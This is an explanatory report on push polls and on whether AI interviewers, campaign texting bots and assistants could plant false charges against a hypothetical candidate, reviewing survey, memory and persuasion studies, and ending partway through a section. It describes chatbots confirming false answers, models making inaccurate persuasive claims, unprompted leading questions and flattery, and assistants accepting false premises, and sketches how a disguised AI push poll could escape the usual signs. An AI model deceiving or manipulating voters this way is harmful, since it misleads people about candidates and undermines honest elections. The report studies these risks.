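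Voters also know little about an unfamiliar candidate that they could weigh against a charge. The Obama calls seemed to lower support for the challenger, Mitt Romney, by 5.5 points and raise support for Obama, who was well known as president, by 3.5. Nickerson notes that the difference may be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if opinions of less familiar candidates are easier to change. Velden would be most at risk if the ballot for mayor has no party labels and the local paper rarely covers the race.

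Some charges can cost a candidate votes even when voters know his party. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an organization that supported abortion rights used a survey to find voters who shared its view, then sent them mail saying that the sitting senator did not. The mailing shifted their votes by about 4 points. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates*, warn that this is hard to repeat, because a campaign needs an opponent whose real position would upset many of his own supporters and a way to identify those people. Push pollers who are willing to lie have an easier task, since they can make up a charge that would upset almost anyone.

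### No field experiment on an actual push poll

No published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned voters to receive a push poll. None of the treatments in Kalla and Broockman's collection is described as a push poll. Such a study would be hard to do ethically because researchers would have to deceive thousands of voters about a real candidate during an election. A campaign could run the experiment in secret, but it would have little reason to publish the results. Past elections, such as McCain's 2000 loss in South Carolina, can't replace an experiment because nobody knows how the people who got smear calls would have voted without them.

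Using the laboratory results to fill this gap can badly mislead, as research on corruption shows. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) combined experiments that told people about corrupt acts by politicians. In survey experiments, the information reduced support for a candidate by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments, where people voted in real elections, it had no effect on average. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, likewise found no overall effect on voting when they combined six field experiments under an analysis plan fixed in advance.

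Part of the gap may arise because some voters in the field experiments never see a leaflet or pay attention to it. But *Corruption Information and Vote Share* also points out that people in a survey want to give the respectable answer and can reject a corrupt candidate without giving anything up. In a real election, they may have to give up a party or a policy they care about. An experiment with an invented candidate has the same weakness. The participants have no existing loyalty to the candidate, hear no reply from her, and usually choose soon after the question, before its effect has much time to fade.

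The field experiments could instead understate the effect of push polls, because they tested open persuasion. The Obama volunteers said whom they were calling for, and Kalla and Broockman's canvassers named their organization before starting what they called "a quick survey". A caller who passes for a neutral researcher might be more persuasive. A shocking rumor could also spread to people who never got a call, and an experiment that only compares people who were called with people who weren't would miss some of that effect.

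The uncertainty matters in a race like Velden's. Suppose the call center tries 40,000 households and reaches 16 percent of them, as the Obama volunteers did, which makes 6,400 conversations. If push polls do no better than ordinary campaign contact just before a general election, they would change about 8 votes. If they work as well as the Obama calls did in the first few days, they would change about 340, which could decide a close race for mayor.

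## How is AI already used to question voters?

A language model can hold 6,400 conversations about Nora Velden at once, while a call center would need a room full of callers to hold that many in the last week of a campaign. Survey researchers have begun to test AI interviewers, which are language models that ask survey questions by text or voice and can compose their own follow-ups. Political campaigns use similar systems to text with voters, and a growing number did so before the November 2026 US midterm elections. A push poll run by AI would ask questions the way the researchers' interviewers do, but its purpose would be to win votes, like the campaigns' messages, rather than to measure opinion.

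### Reading from a script

An AI phone interviewer combines three programs. One transcribes the respondent's speech, a language model interprets the answer and writes what to say next, and a third program reads the text aloud. Older automated surveys played recordings and asked people to press a key, so they couldn't handle interruptions or vague answers.

In April 2025 the company VKL Research tested its AI interviewer on 104 members of a paid survey panel run by SSRS, an American polling firm (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, *AI Telephone Surveying*, 2025). The full questionnaire had 123 questions and took half an hour, though some people got a version with 46. The interviewer said at the start that it was an AI. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during this introduction and 30 finished the survey. People who had never signed up for surveys would probably hang up more often.

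The system had to read each question exactly as written and shuffle some of the questions and answer choices, as professional surveys do. In an earlier trial, it had misinterpreted answers. When the choices included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and a person just said "liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. VKL then changed the system to ask.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this study and two others of AI voice interviewers. None of the three reported that the interviewer invented questions or answer choices, or asked questions out of order. This is encouraging, but the studies may not have checked for such errors, and three of the four researchers who wrote the review worked for VKL.

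The polling company Gallup has run larger trials, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon explain that the AI follows a script but has to interpret free speech, so it may treat the same answer from two people differently. Human interviewers do this too. Marlar and Leon also say that a respondent who isn't told the interviewer is a machine could now complete an entire interview without realizing it.

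Keeping to a script protects respondents only if the script is fair. An AI interviewer that reads every question word for word would also read the one about Velden's hidden report, to as many people as its operator wanted.

### Writing its own follow-ups

An AI interviewer that writes its own questions could plant a claim that no one wrote into the questionnaire. Suppose it asks a voter in Velden's town what matters most to her in the race, and she says clean water. It could ask her to say more, or it could ask how Velden's handling of the lead report has affected her view. The second question assumes that there was a report. The operator might have wanted this question, or the model might have found the report in its background material and treated it as common knowledge.

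In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared an AI interviewer with people who had some training in interviewing. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with one or the other about getting help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer worked from the same main questions, added their own follow-ups, and were told to avoid leading questions. The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview and took about 3 seconds to produce each one, while the human interviewers asked 14 and took 39 seconds. Seven of the AI's 20 interviews reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions. Five of its 20 students skipped questions, which no student did with a human interviewer. On the first day, an earlier version of the AI had repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers threw out four interviews and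 revised the system.

Guven and colleagues rated the students' answers for relevance and detail, but they did not report how often either kind of interviewer broke the rule against leading questions. A sample exchange in their paper, included to show the chat window, contains a mildly leading question. After a respondent recalls being about 20 when the green transition first came to mind, the interviewer asks what "specific event or experience" led to this, though there may not have been one. The researchers don't say whether the AI or a person wrote the question, and people often ask questions like it without meaning to mislead anyone.

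In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 15 students by voice about their use of AI tools, then classified all 428 of the AI's turns. They had told the AI to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 percent of its turns with a question contained at least two, and students often answered only the first. The AI rarely asked for an example or more detail.

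The AI also tended to endorse opinions that the students had not yet settled on. After one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, it replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes" and then asked about the drawbacks. Another student thought the AI had added a bias. Zhang and colleagues did not count these endorsements, and praising an idea is milder than presupposing a misdeed. But if an AI interviewer told a worried voter that the lead report was serious, it would be treating the report as real, even if its next question was neutral.

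In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) studied AI interviews about migration with 571 people in Germany. The AI interviewer had instructions to stay neutral and not steer anyone toward an answer. People who completed the interview rated its impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, and fewer than 1 percent of respondents reported offensive or inappropriate behavior. These ratings can't rule out leading questions, because people often accept a question's presuppositions without noticing them.

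Most of these studies used models well behind today's best, so the faults may have changed. But newer models don't necessarily follow old instructions better. When Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a pretest, the interviewer wandered off topic and asked too many follow-ups, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. Tirumala and colleagues found mixed evidence on the quality of AI follow-ups, and noted that different system prompts can greatly change what an interviewer asks. It is still unknown how often AI interviewers ask leading questions, and the rate probably depends heavily on the operator.

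### Campaign texts that end in a question

Campaigns have mostly used AI to text voters. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, clients of Convos, one of the companies selling this service, first supply material such as the candidate's biography and positions. The AI draws on this material when it texts voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person nearly always writes the opening message and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos advises campaigns to keep the opening message short and end it with a question.

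The AI then replies within about 30 seconds, in whatever language the voter uses. Javaid writes that campaigns also use such systems to learn what each voter wants from a representative, and then shape later messages to match. Convos can tell its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

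The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of spring 2026. A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to help elect Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, by texting voters it had identified as undecided. It told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded, a response rate of about 0.9 percent (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but no one has shown that the texts made a difference.

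Vector Political, another company in this business, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, equal to 0.8 to 1.2 percent of the number of texts. All these figures come from companies selling the service or from a client, and they aren't entirely consistent. Vector also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, which would mean at least 125,000 replies if every text had gone to a different person. Perhaps many people got several texts, or Vector doesn't count replies that only ask it to stop as conversations.

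If about 1 percent of texts start a conversation, 40,000 texts in Velden's town would start about 400, far fewer than the 6,400 that a call center might manage. But people can read a text without answering it, so if the opening message contained the accusation about the lead report, the number of conversations would be a poor measure of how many people had seen it.

AI phone calls are rarer. In late 2023 an AI caller named Ashley made thousands of calls for Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use…* (2023). In April 2026 a Republican operative still described AI agents that persuade voters by phone as something for the near future, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*.

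One legal obstacle is that since 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone calls, has required consent before anyone calls a cellphone with an AI-generated voice. The conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to exempt political calls before the midterms. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) opposed the request on behalf of a consumer group. The FCC was considering it in early October, according to AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), but Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the agency had no plans to act on it.

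### How these texts differ from a push poll

The sender of the Wisconsin text identified itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record and why it mattered. Anyone who read the text could see that it was promoting a candidate and wasn't a survey, so it was not a push poll.

It was less clear who had paid for it. The lines that Wisconsin Public Radio quotes name Taylor but not Defend Our Courts, so a voter could easily have thought they came from Taylor's own campaign. One Ohio voter told Javaid that she has no idea who is behind the political texts she gets, even when an AI claims to be giving her good information.

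Convos encourages campaigns to disclose that an AI is writing, but doesn't require it. Some people in the texting business think campaigns should always say so at once. That would be more honest, but it wouldn't settle whether a message is a push poll, which depends on whether it is disguised as a survey. A fake survey is still a push poll if it admits that a machine is asking the questions. Hiding the use of AI doesn't turn an open request for votes into one.

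Campaigns can also disguise persuasion more mildly, by saying that they want to listen. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he dislikes AI but used it to text voters because he wanted them to feel heard. There is no reason to doubt him, and a campaign that reads the replies is in some sense listening. Listening becomes a pretext if the campaign asks a question only to start a conversation in which the AI can try to persuade the voter. A voter who sees only her own conversation can't tell whether the campaign is doing this.

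No journalist, regulator or campaign appears to have documented a push poll conducted by AI, or filed a complaint about one. This is only weak evidence that none has taken place, because each voter sees just one conversation and may not know it is with a machine. The companies also told Javaid that their clients prefer not to discuss using AI texting.

People still complain about push polls that don't seem to involve AI. In September 2026 Hanu Karlapalem, a Democratic candidate for the Alabama legislature, complained to the state about texts from a "Lucy" at the "Voter Opinion Center". Alabama Politics' *Karlapalem Campaign Files Formal Complaint Over Deceptive “Push Poll” Targeting HD4 Voters* (2026), a press release from his campaign, says the texts led to a 24-question online survey that asked people how they would vote, praised his opponent, made hostile statements about Karlapalem that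 his campaign calls lies, and then asked again how they would vote.

The hidden sponsor and the seemingly false name fit a push poll. But 24 questions is a lot for a push poll, and asking about the vote before and after the attacks is a sensible way to measure their effect. It could have been a message test, and the number of people who got the text would be a better clue than the questions. Neither that number nor who paid for the survey is in the press release.

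### Persuading and measuring in the same conversation

Traditional push pollers saved money by keeping calls short and not recording the answers. AI conversations produce written records automatically, and another model can analyze thousands of them. Wuttke and colleagues had a language model divide their interviews into about 16,000 passages and label each by topic and type of argument, and researchers checked the results. A campaign could therefore spread the charge about Velden and, in the same conversations, learn who believed it and what else those voters cared about.

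Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also began with a quick survey before trying to persuade people, so combining the two isn't new. AI makes it cheaper to do this with everyone and to keep their answers.

Respondents still drop out of long surveys, even when each question costs little to ask. In the SSRS panel test, 57 percent of people who started the long questionnaire finished it, compared with 73 percent for the long and short versions combined. A push poller who only wants people to hear one accusation might still prefer a short call.

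Such conversations may also be a poor measure of public opinion. In Wisconsin, the campaign texted people who seemed undecided, and only about 1 percent replied. Those who did may have been unusually interested in the race or unusually annoyed by the text. Ten thousand replies from such people can give a worse picture of the electorate than a random sample of 600. Phone conversations are also subject to speech recognition errors. Tirumala and colleagues cite a study in which live transcription got about 11 percent of words wrong.

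A campaign may question voters to decide what to say next to each of them. Each voter's answers are then useful even if they represent nobody else, so the campaign has a reason to question far more people than a pollster would. A random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and questioning 6,400 people would only reduce that to a little over 1. Pollsters seldom need the extra precision, so AAPOR treats a very large number of calls as a warning sign of a push poll. But a campaign that tailors its messages can truthfully say that it wanted answers from all 6,400.

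The table shows what would happen to AAPOR's and the Insights Association's signs of a push poll if an AI held long conversations and its operator kept the answers.

| Sign of a push poll | With an AI that also collects data |
|---|---|
| One or a few questions | Disappears, because more questions cost the operator very little |
| No demographic questions | Disappears, because the answers help the campaign choose later messages |
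| A single candidate or issue | Can disappear, because there is time to ask about others |
| Uniformly negative tone | Weaker, because most of the questions can be neutral |
| No name or a phony one | Remains if the sponsor wants to stay hidden |
| No random sample | Remains, but only someone with the calling records can check |
| Very large number of people | Remains in the records, but the campaign has another explanation for it |

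No campaign appears to have combined AI interviewers and campaign texts behind a fake survey, so what follows is inferred from what each can already do separately. If a campaign did combine them, a voter who knew the usual signs of a push poll would have little besides the caller's identity to help recognize it. The campaign could also defend itself by producing the data it collected, which traditional push pollers couldn't do because they collected none.

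That defense would work if a push poll were defined as a poll whose answers nobody analyzes. It wouldn't satisfy AAPOR's ethics code, which forbids campaigning under the guise of research whether or not anyone keeps the results. The better test is whether the caller told people truthfully what the conversation was for. Voters seem to care about this difference. In a 2026 poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43 percent found it acceptable for campaigns to analyze voter data with AI, but only 26 percent accepted personalized messages. Someone who agrees to a survey so that her opinion will count has not agreed to let a campaign use her answers to persuade her.

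## Does an AI questioner plant claims better than a form does?

The texts that Hanu Karlapalem complained about led voters to an ordinary online form. A form gives everyone the same questions and can't react to the answers, while an AI interviewer can praise an answer, dispute it or add to it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such reactions make people more likely to pick up false details from misleading questions. Elizabeth Loftus, who had asked students about the nonexistent barn in the 1970s, was a co-author.

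### Misleading questions about a robbery

The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store and randomly split them into four groups of 50. Three of the groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

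One group answered the questions on an online form. Another answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot, which asked one question at a time and didn't comment on the answers. A third group used a generative chatbot, which asked the same questions and responded to each answer using the language model GPT-4. The control group skipped this stage. A few minutes later, everyone answered questions about what they had seen in the video, and 194 people answered the same questions again after a week. The table gives the percentage of the five false details that people in each group remembered.

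| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Online form | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

These are percentages of details, not people, although the paper sometimes calls them percentages of users. The average person in the generative group remembered 1.82 of the five false details on the first day.

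Even on a form, the misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories. Having a scripted chatbot ask the same questions made little difference, and the gap between it and the form could easily be due to chance. The generative chatbot produced clearly more false memories than either.

However, the generative chatbot did more than ask questions. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer fit the evidence, and usually to elaborate. When one person agreed that there was a camera where the robbers dropped off the car, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the car and the robbers' faces. When another person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the person later reported having seen one.

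In the experiment, a chatbot that asked misleading questions and then lied about the evidence planted more false memories than a form that only asked the questions. This doesn't show that a language model is better at asking them. A form that displayed the same false feedback after each answer might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

An AI interviewer in Nora Velden's town could do something similar by telling voters that their suspicions about the lead report matched the town's records. It would then be making a false claim in writing, so the campaign could no longer say it had only asked a question.

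The gap in false memories between the generative chatbot group and the form group shrank from 14.8 percentage points to 7.6 within a week, because false memories became more common in the form group and stayed level in the generative group. Chan and colleagues suggest that memories planted by a chatbot are more stable. But the control group's rate also almost doubled, perhaps because the questions on the first day had introduced everyone to the false details. After a week, people in the generative group were still more confident in their false memories than people in the scripted chatbot group, which is better evidence of a lasting effect.

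### Later studies of chatbots and memory

No one appears to have repeated the robbery experiment, either in its original form or with a generative chatbot that gives no feedback on the answers. Some of the same researchers ran a related study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), in which 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, while others discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot caused more false memories than a misleading summary did. This suggests that conversation itself can increase false memories, but the study compared a chatbot with a text, not with a questionnaire. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested memory immediately and used material that had no personal importance to the participants.

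Chatbots can also help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), people who gave a chatbot a first account of an event remembered it better in a later interview. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, ChatGPT and untrained adults questioned children about a video. Both used the same proportion of recommended questions, such as open-ended ones, though the adults asked many more questions overall. An AI questioner doesn't necessarily distort what people remember, and the operator's instructions probably matter more than whether a machine is asking.

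### Chatbots that argue openly

Much larger experiments have tested chatbots that try to change people's political opinions by arguing with them. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model, typically for about nine minutes, then rated the statement again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

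These conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. This is the study's closest comparison of a chatbot with a form, but the message was an argument and asked no questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made the models more persuasive. The table shows how four changes affected persuasion and the accuracy of the models' claims.

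| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent in one version of GPT-4o |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | Share of accurate claims fell by 2 percentage points |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims fell by about 13 percentage points |
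| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when the researchers finished their training in the same way |

Tailoring the arguments to each person added only about 0.4 points. The most persuasive combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points, and almost 30 percent of their factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

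The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

One set of instructions, which resembled an interview, told the model to draw out the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing. This worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so starting with questions gave the models no advantage. But the models still argued openly afterward, which makes the result weak evidence about claims hidden in questions.

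### Why a survey might weaken the AI's advantage

In newer experiments, AI models competed with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. It wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 factual claims per conversation.

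The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it wait as long as a person would before replying. With these limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver.

An AI posing as a pollster couldn't fully use this advantage, because a survey interviewer who wrote 300 words between questions would soon look like a campaigner. But short messages can still persuade. The coached debaters moved opinions by almost 10 points, and the restricted AI matched them.

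People in these experiments were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A voter who has never heard of the lead report would probably find it just as hard to tell that an AI interviewer had invented it.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that contacts voters in the last week before an election would lose much less of the effect by the time they vote.

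### Persuading people about candidates

Those experiments dealt with policies, while push polls usually attack a person. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

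Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so a chatbot can change how people feel about a candidate without a disguise. This seems to conflict with Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment, in which naming the lawyer behind misleading questions removed most of their effect. Both results could be right, because a chatbot that argues openly can give reasons and evidence, while a leading question gives the listener little to rely on besides trust in the person asking. Lin and colleagues didn't compare a disclosed chatbot with a disguised one, so their study can't show whether a disguise would have increased the effect.

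In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because models have more information about some subjects than others.

### Leading questions in spoken conversations

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) studied something closer to an interview. People in the United Kingdom talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The AI began by asking whether they thought feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told it to hold one of these positions, or gave it no position, but never told it to persuade anyone. They explained its instructions to the participants afterward. Including a control group who recorded their views without talking to an AI, the study had 616 participants.

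An AI assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people's opinions 0.96 points toward that view on a scale from 0 to 10. An AI assigned the opposite view moved them 0.38 points toward that one. The AI with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points toward the view that feminism had not gone far enough, so an AI interviewer could influence people in a direction its operator never chose.

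Frantzi and colleagues also looked for leading questions, which presuppose something and guide the person to confirm it. Two researchers separately read the same 19 transcripts, and each found leading questions in all of them. So a model can ask leading questions without anyone telling it to, at least when its job is to discuss a subject and keep the conversation going. Survey interviewers work under stricter instructions and may ask fewer of them.

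The study can't show how much these questions changed people's minds, because the researchers did not control which conversations contained them. The AI that argued feminism had gone too far asked leading questions in more of its conversations than the AI that argued the opposite, but had a smaller effect. It also hedged more and offered less evidence, which could explain its smaller effect.

Flattery did not seem to help either. The AI was excessively agreeable in about nine out of ten conversations, and this made people like the conversation more, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between agreeableness and changes of opinion. Agreement did seem to make a large difference in the robbery experiment, possibly because the police chatbot claimed to have evidence that a person's answer was correct, while GPT-4o mostly praised people's opinions.

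### The missing experiment

The persuasive chatbots in these studies made arguments, and the generative police chatbot confirmed false answers. None of the studies measured how well a language model can persuade someone with a question alone, or varied whether people thought they were taking a neutral survey. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of either factor in a conversation with an AI.

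Such an experiment would need four versions of an interview about an invented candidate like Velden.

| | AI says it is conducting a neutral survey | AI says it works for Velden's opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks how people would vote if they learned she hid a lead report | Disguised question | Disclosed question |
| AI states that she hid a lead report | Disguised statement | Disclosed statement |

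Everything else would have to stay the same, including the other questions and the interview length, and the AI could not comment on people's answers. A control group would get an interview that never mentioned the report. A week later, a separate survey would ask everyone whether Velden had hidden a report and whether they would vote for her. To find out whether an AI plants the claim better than a form does, the researchers would also need to give all the versions to other people as online forms.

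The most informative result would be how much the disguise helps a question compared with a statement:

> (disguised question − disclosed question) − (disguised statement − disclosed statement)

Each term is the percentage of people who believe the charge a week later. A positive result would mean questions depend on the disguise more than statements do. Swann and colleagues' fishbowl experiment gives some reason to expect this, since leading questions on their own had no effect once listeners knew the questions were chosen at random. But a statement also loses force when it comes from an opponent, so the result could be zero or negative.

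The experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 5,400 people across the four versions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between questions and statements as small as the 3.2-point rise in conspiracy beliefs that Clifford and Sullivan found. They would need about 21,000 to detect an equally small result from the formula above, because the formula combines the random error of four groups. That is expensive but possible, since the largest study of persuasive chatbots had more than three times that many participants. An invented candidate would also protect real politicians from the charge, and the researchers could tell participants about the deception afterward.

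### How many votes could it change?

Without that experiment, we can only make a rough estimate of what an AI push poll would do in an election. The simplest version multiplies three numbers:

> votes changed = people contacted × share who reply × change in the vote per conversation

Suppose a campaign sends texts to 40,000 people in Velden's town, and the texts affect only those who reply. The table uses three possible effects. The lowest, 0.13 percentage points, is Kalla and Broockman's average for ordinary campaign contact shortly before a general election. The middle one is the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters, and the highest is the 12.9-point shift on policies in the 2026 experiments. The calculation assumes that a one-point shift in opinion changes one vote in every 100 conversations and that the shift doesn't fade before the election.

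| Share who reply | Conversations | Votes changed at 0.13 points | At 3.9 points | At 12.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 400 | 1 | 16 | 52 |
| 5 percent | 2,000 | 3 | 78 | 258 |
| 10 percent | 4,000 | 5 | 156 | 516 |
| 16 percent | 6,400 | 8 | 250 | 826 |

The two larger estimates are probably too high. The participants had signed up for online studies and were willing to talk about politics with a chatbot. A shift on a rating scale also doesn't always change a vote. And the chatbots argued openly, so a question might persuade less.

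The reply rate matters as much as the AI's persuasiveness. With an effect of 3.9 points, the campaign changes 16 votes if 1 percent of people reply, close to the response rate in Wisconsin, and 250 if 16 percent do. A chatbot with the middle effect and a 5 percent reply rate changes more votes than one with the highest effect and a 1 percent reply rate. Discussing the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is.

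When few people reply, the opening text could matter more than the conversations. If 30,000 people read a charge against Velden without answering and it changed their votes by 0.13 points, the campaign would gain 39 votes, more than twice the 16 it would get from 400 conversations at the middle effect. This estimate is very uncertain, because the true average effect could be zero rather than 0.13 points. But the campaign wouldn't need an AI for this, since any mass text could carry the same charge.

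A survey disguise might help mainly by getting more people to reply. Some voters who ignore campaign texts might answer someone who says he wants their opinion. If the disguise raised the reply rate from 1 percent to 5 percent, the conversations would change five times as many votes, even if each one was no more persuasive.

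## Can an assistant plant claims while answering a user's questions?

A campaign that texts voters has to get them to reply, but people who use an assistant start the conversation themselves. A voter who asks an assistant about Nora Velden wants information and has no particular reason to think the answer will favor anyone. Expecting neutral help can make the voter less wary, much as a survey disguise would, so the voter doesn't have to mistake the assistant for a pollster.

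### How many voters ask an assistant?

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026. About half of adults use chatbots for something, but only 8 percent were using them to find information about that year's elections. Of those, 76 percent wanted to know candidates' positions and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). So about 3 percent of all adults were asking for help choosing whom to vote for.

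In a poll of registered voters that May, 15 percent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62 percent planned to use Google Search, where an AI summary may appear above the results (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Many people could therefore read an AI's account of a candidate without looking for one.

Voters are wary of such help. In the May poll, only 28 percent of respondents thought AI tools were at least as accurate about candidates as the candidates themselves. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide how to vote.

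Even so, 8 percent of 40,000 voters in Velden's town would be 3,200 people, eight times the 400 conversations that 40,000 campaign texts might start. The real number would be smaller, because fewer people look up a mayoral race than a national election, and those who do would be split among several assistants.

### A false premise in the user's question

In the Pew survey, 71 percent of the people who used chatbots for election information used them to check something they had heard or read. A voter who has just had the push-poll call might do the same, but she may have picked up the caller's assumption along the way:

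> Why did Nora Velden hide the report about lead in the water?

A careful assistant would reply that it can find no evidence she hid one. A careless one might write:

> Officials sometimes hold back such reports to avoid alarming people, and Velden was also facing an election.

This reply accepts the question's presupposition, as a polite listener might. The voter has now heard the charge from a second source, along with a motive, and may not realize that the assistant got it from her.

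Two German-language studies by the same three researchers tested how often models fail to reject false claims built into political questions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) used 1,104 questions that falsely placed the leader of one German party at another party's conference. One asked whether the far-right AfD resented that its leader had held a language course at a conference of the center-right CDU. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) used 882 questions that misstated a party's policy. One asked whether voters resented the AfD for not supporting permanent border controls, although the party does support them.

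The researchers asked three models every question three times. Human readers then judged whether each reply rejected the false premise, accepted it or was too vague to classify. The table shows the percentage of replies that rejected the premise.

| Model | Leader at the wrong conference | Wrong party policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4 | 10.4 |

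GPT-4o probably did better on the conference questions because many of the scenes were absurd. It accepted only 1.9 percent of unlikely premises, such as a politician singing karaoke at a rival's conference, but 18.1 percent of likelier ones, such as a speech. It also rejected 91.4 percent of premises that paired a left-wing party with the far right, but only 69.7 percent of those that paired the left with the center-left. The trigger mattered less and had no consistent effect. GPT-4o accepted the most false premises after verbs such as "regret" and "resent", while Llama had more trouble with other triggers. A mayor hiding an embarrassing report is quite plausible, so models might well accept the charge against Velden.

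Missing knowledge explains only some of these failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each party held each position. Even when GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three of its replies only 53 percent of the time. It got 89.5 percent of direct questions right when the correct answer was yes, but 63.6 percent when it was no. The researchers compare this to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face. In Velden's case, the assistant might also lack the facts, because it may have learned nothing about her.

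GPT-4o tended to reject false premises about the AfD even when it had little information about the party's position. So an assistant could, without being instructed to, reject false charges against one candidate more reliably than those against another.

### Do newer models do better?

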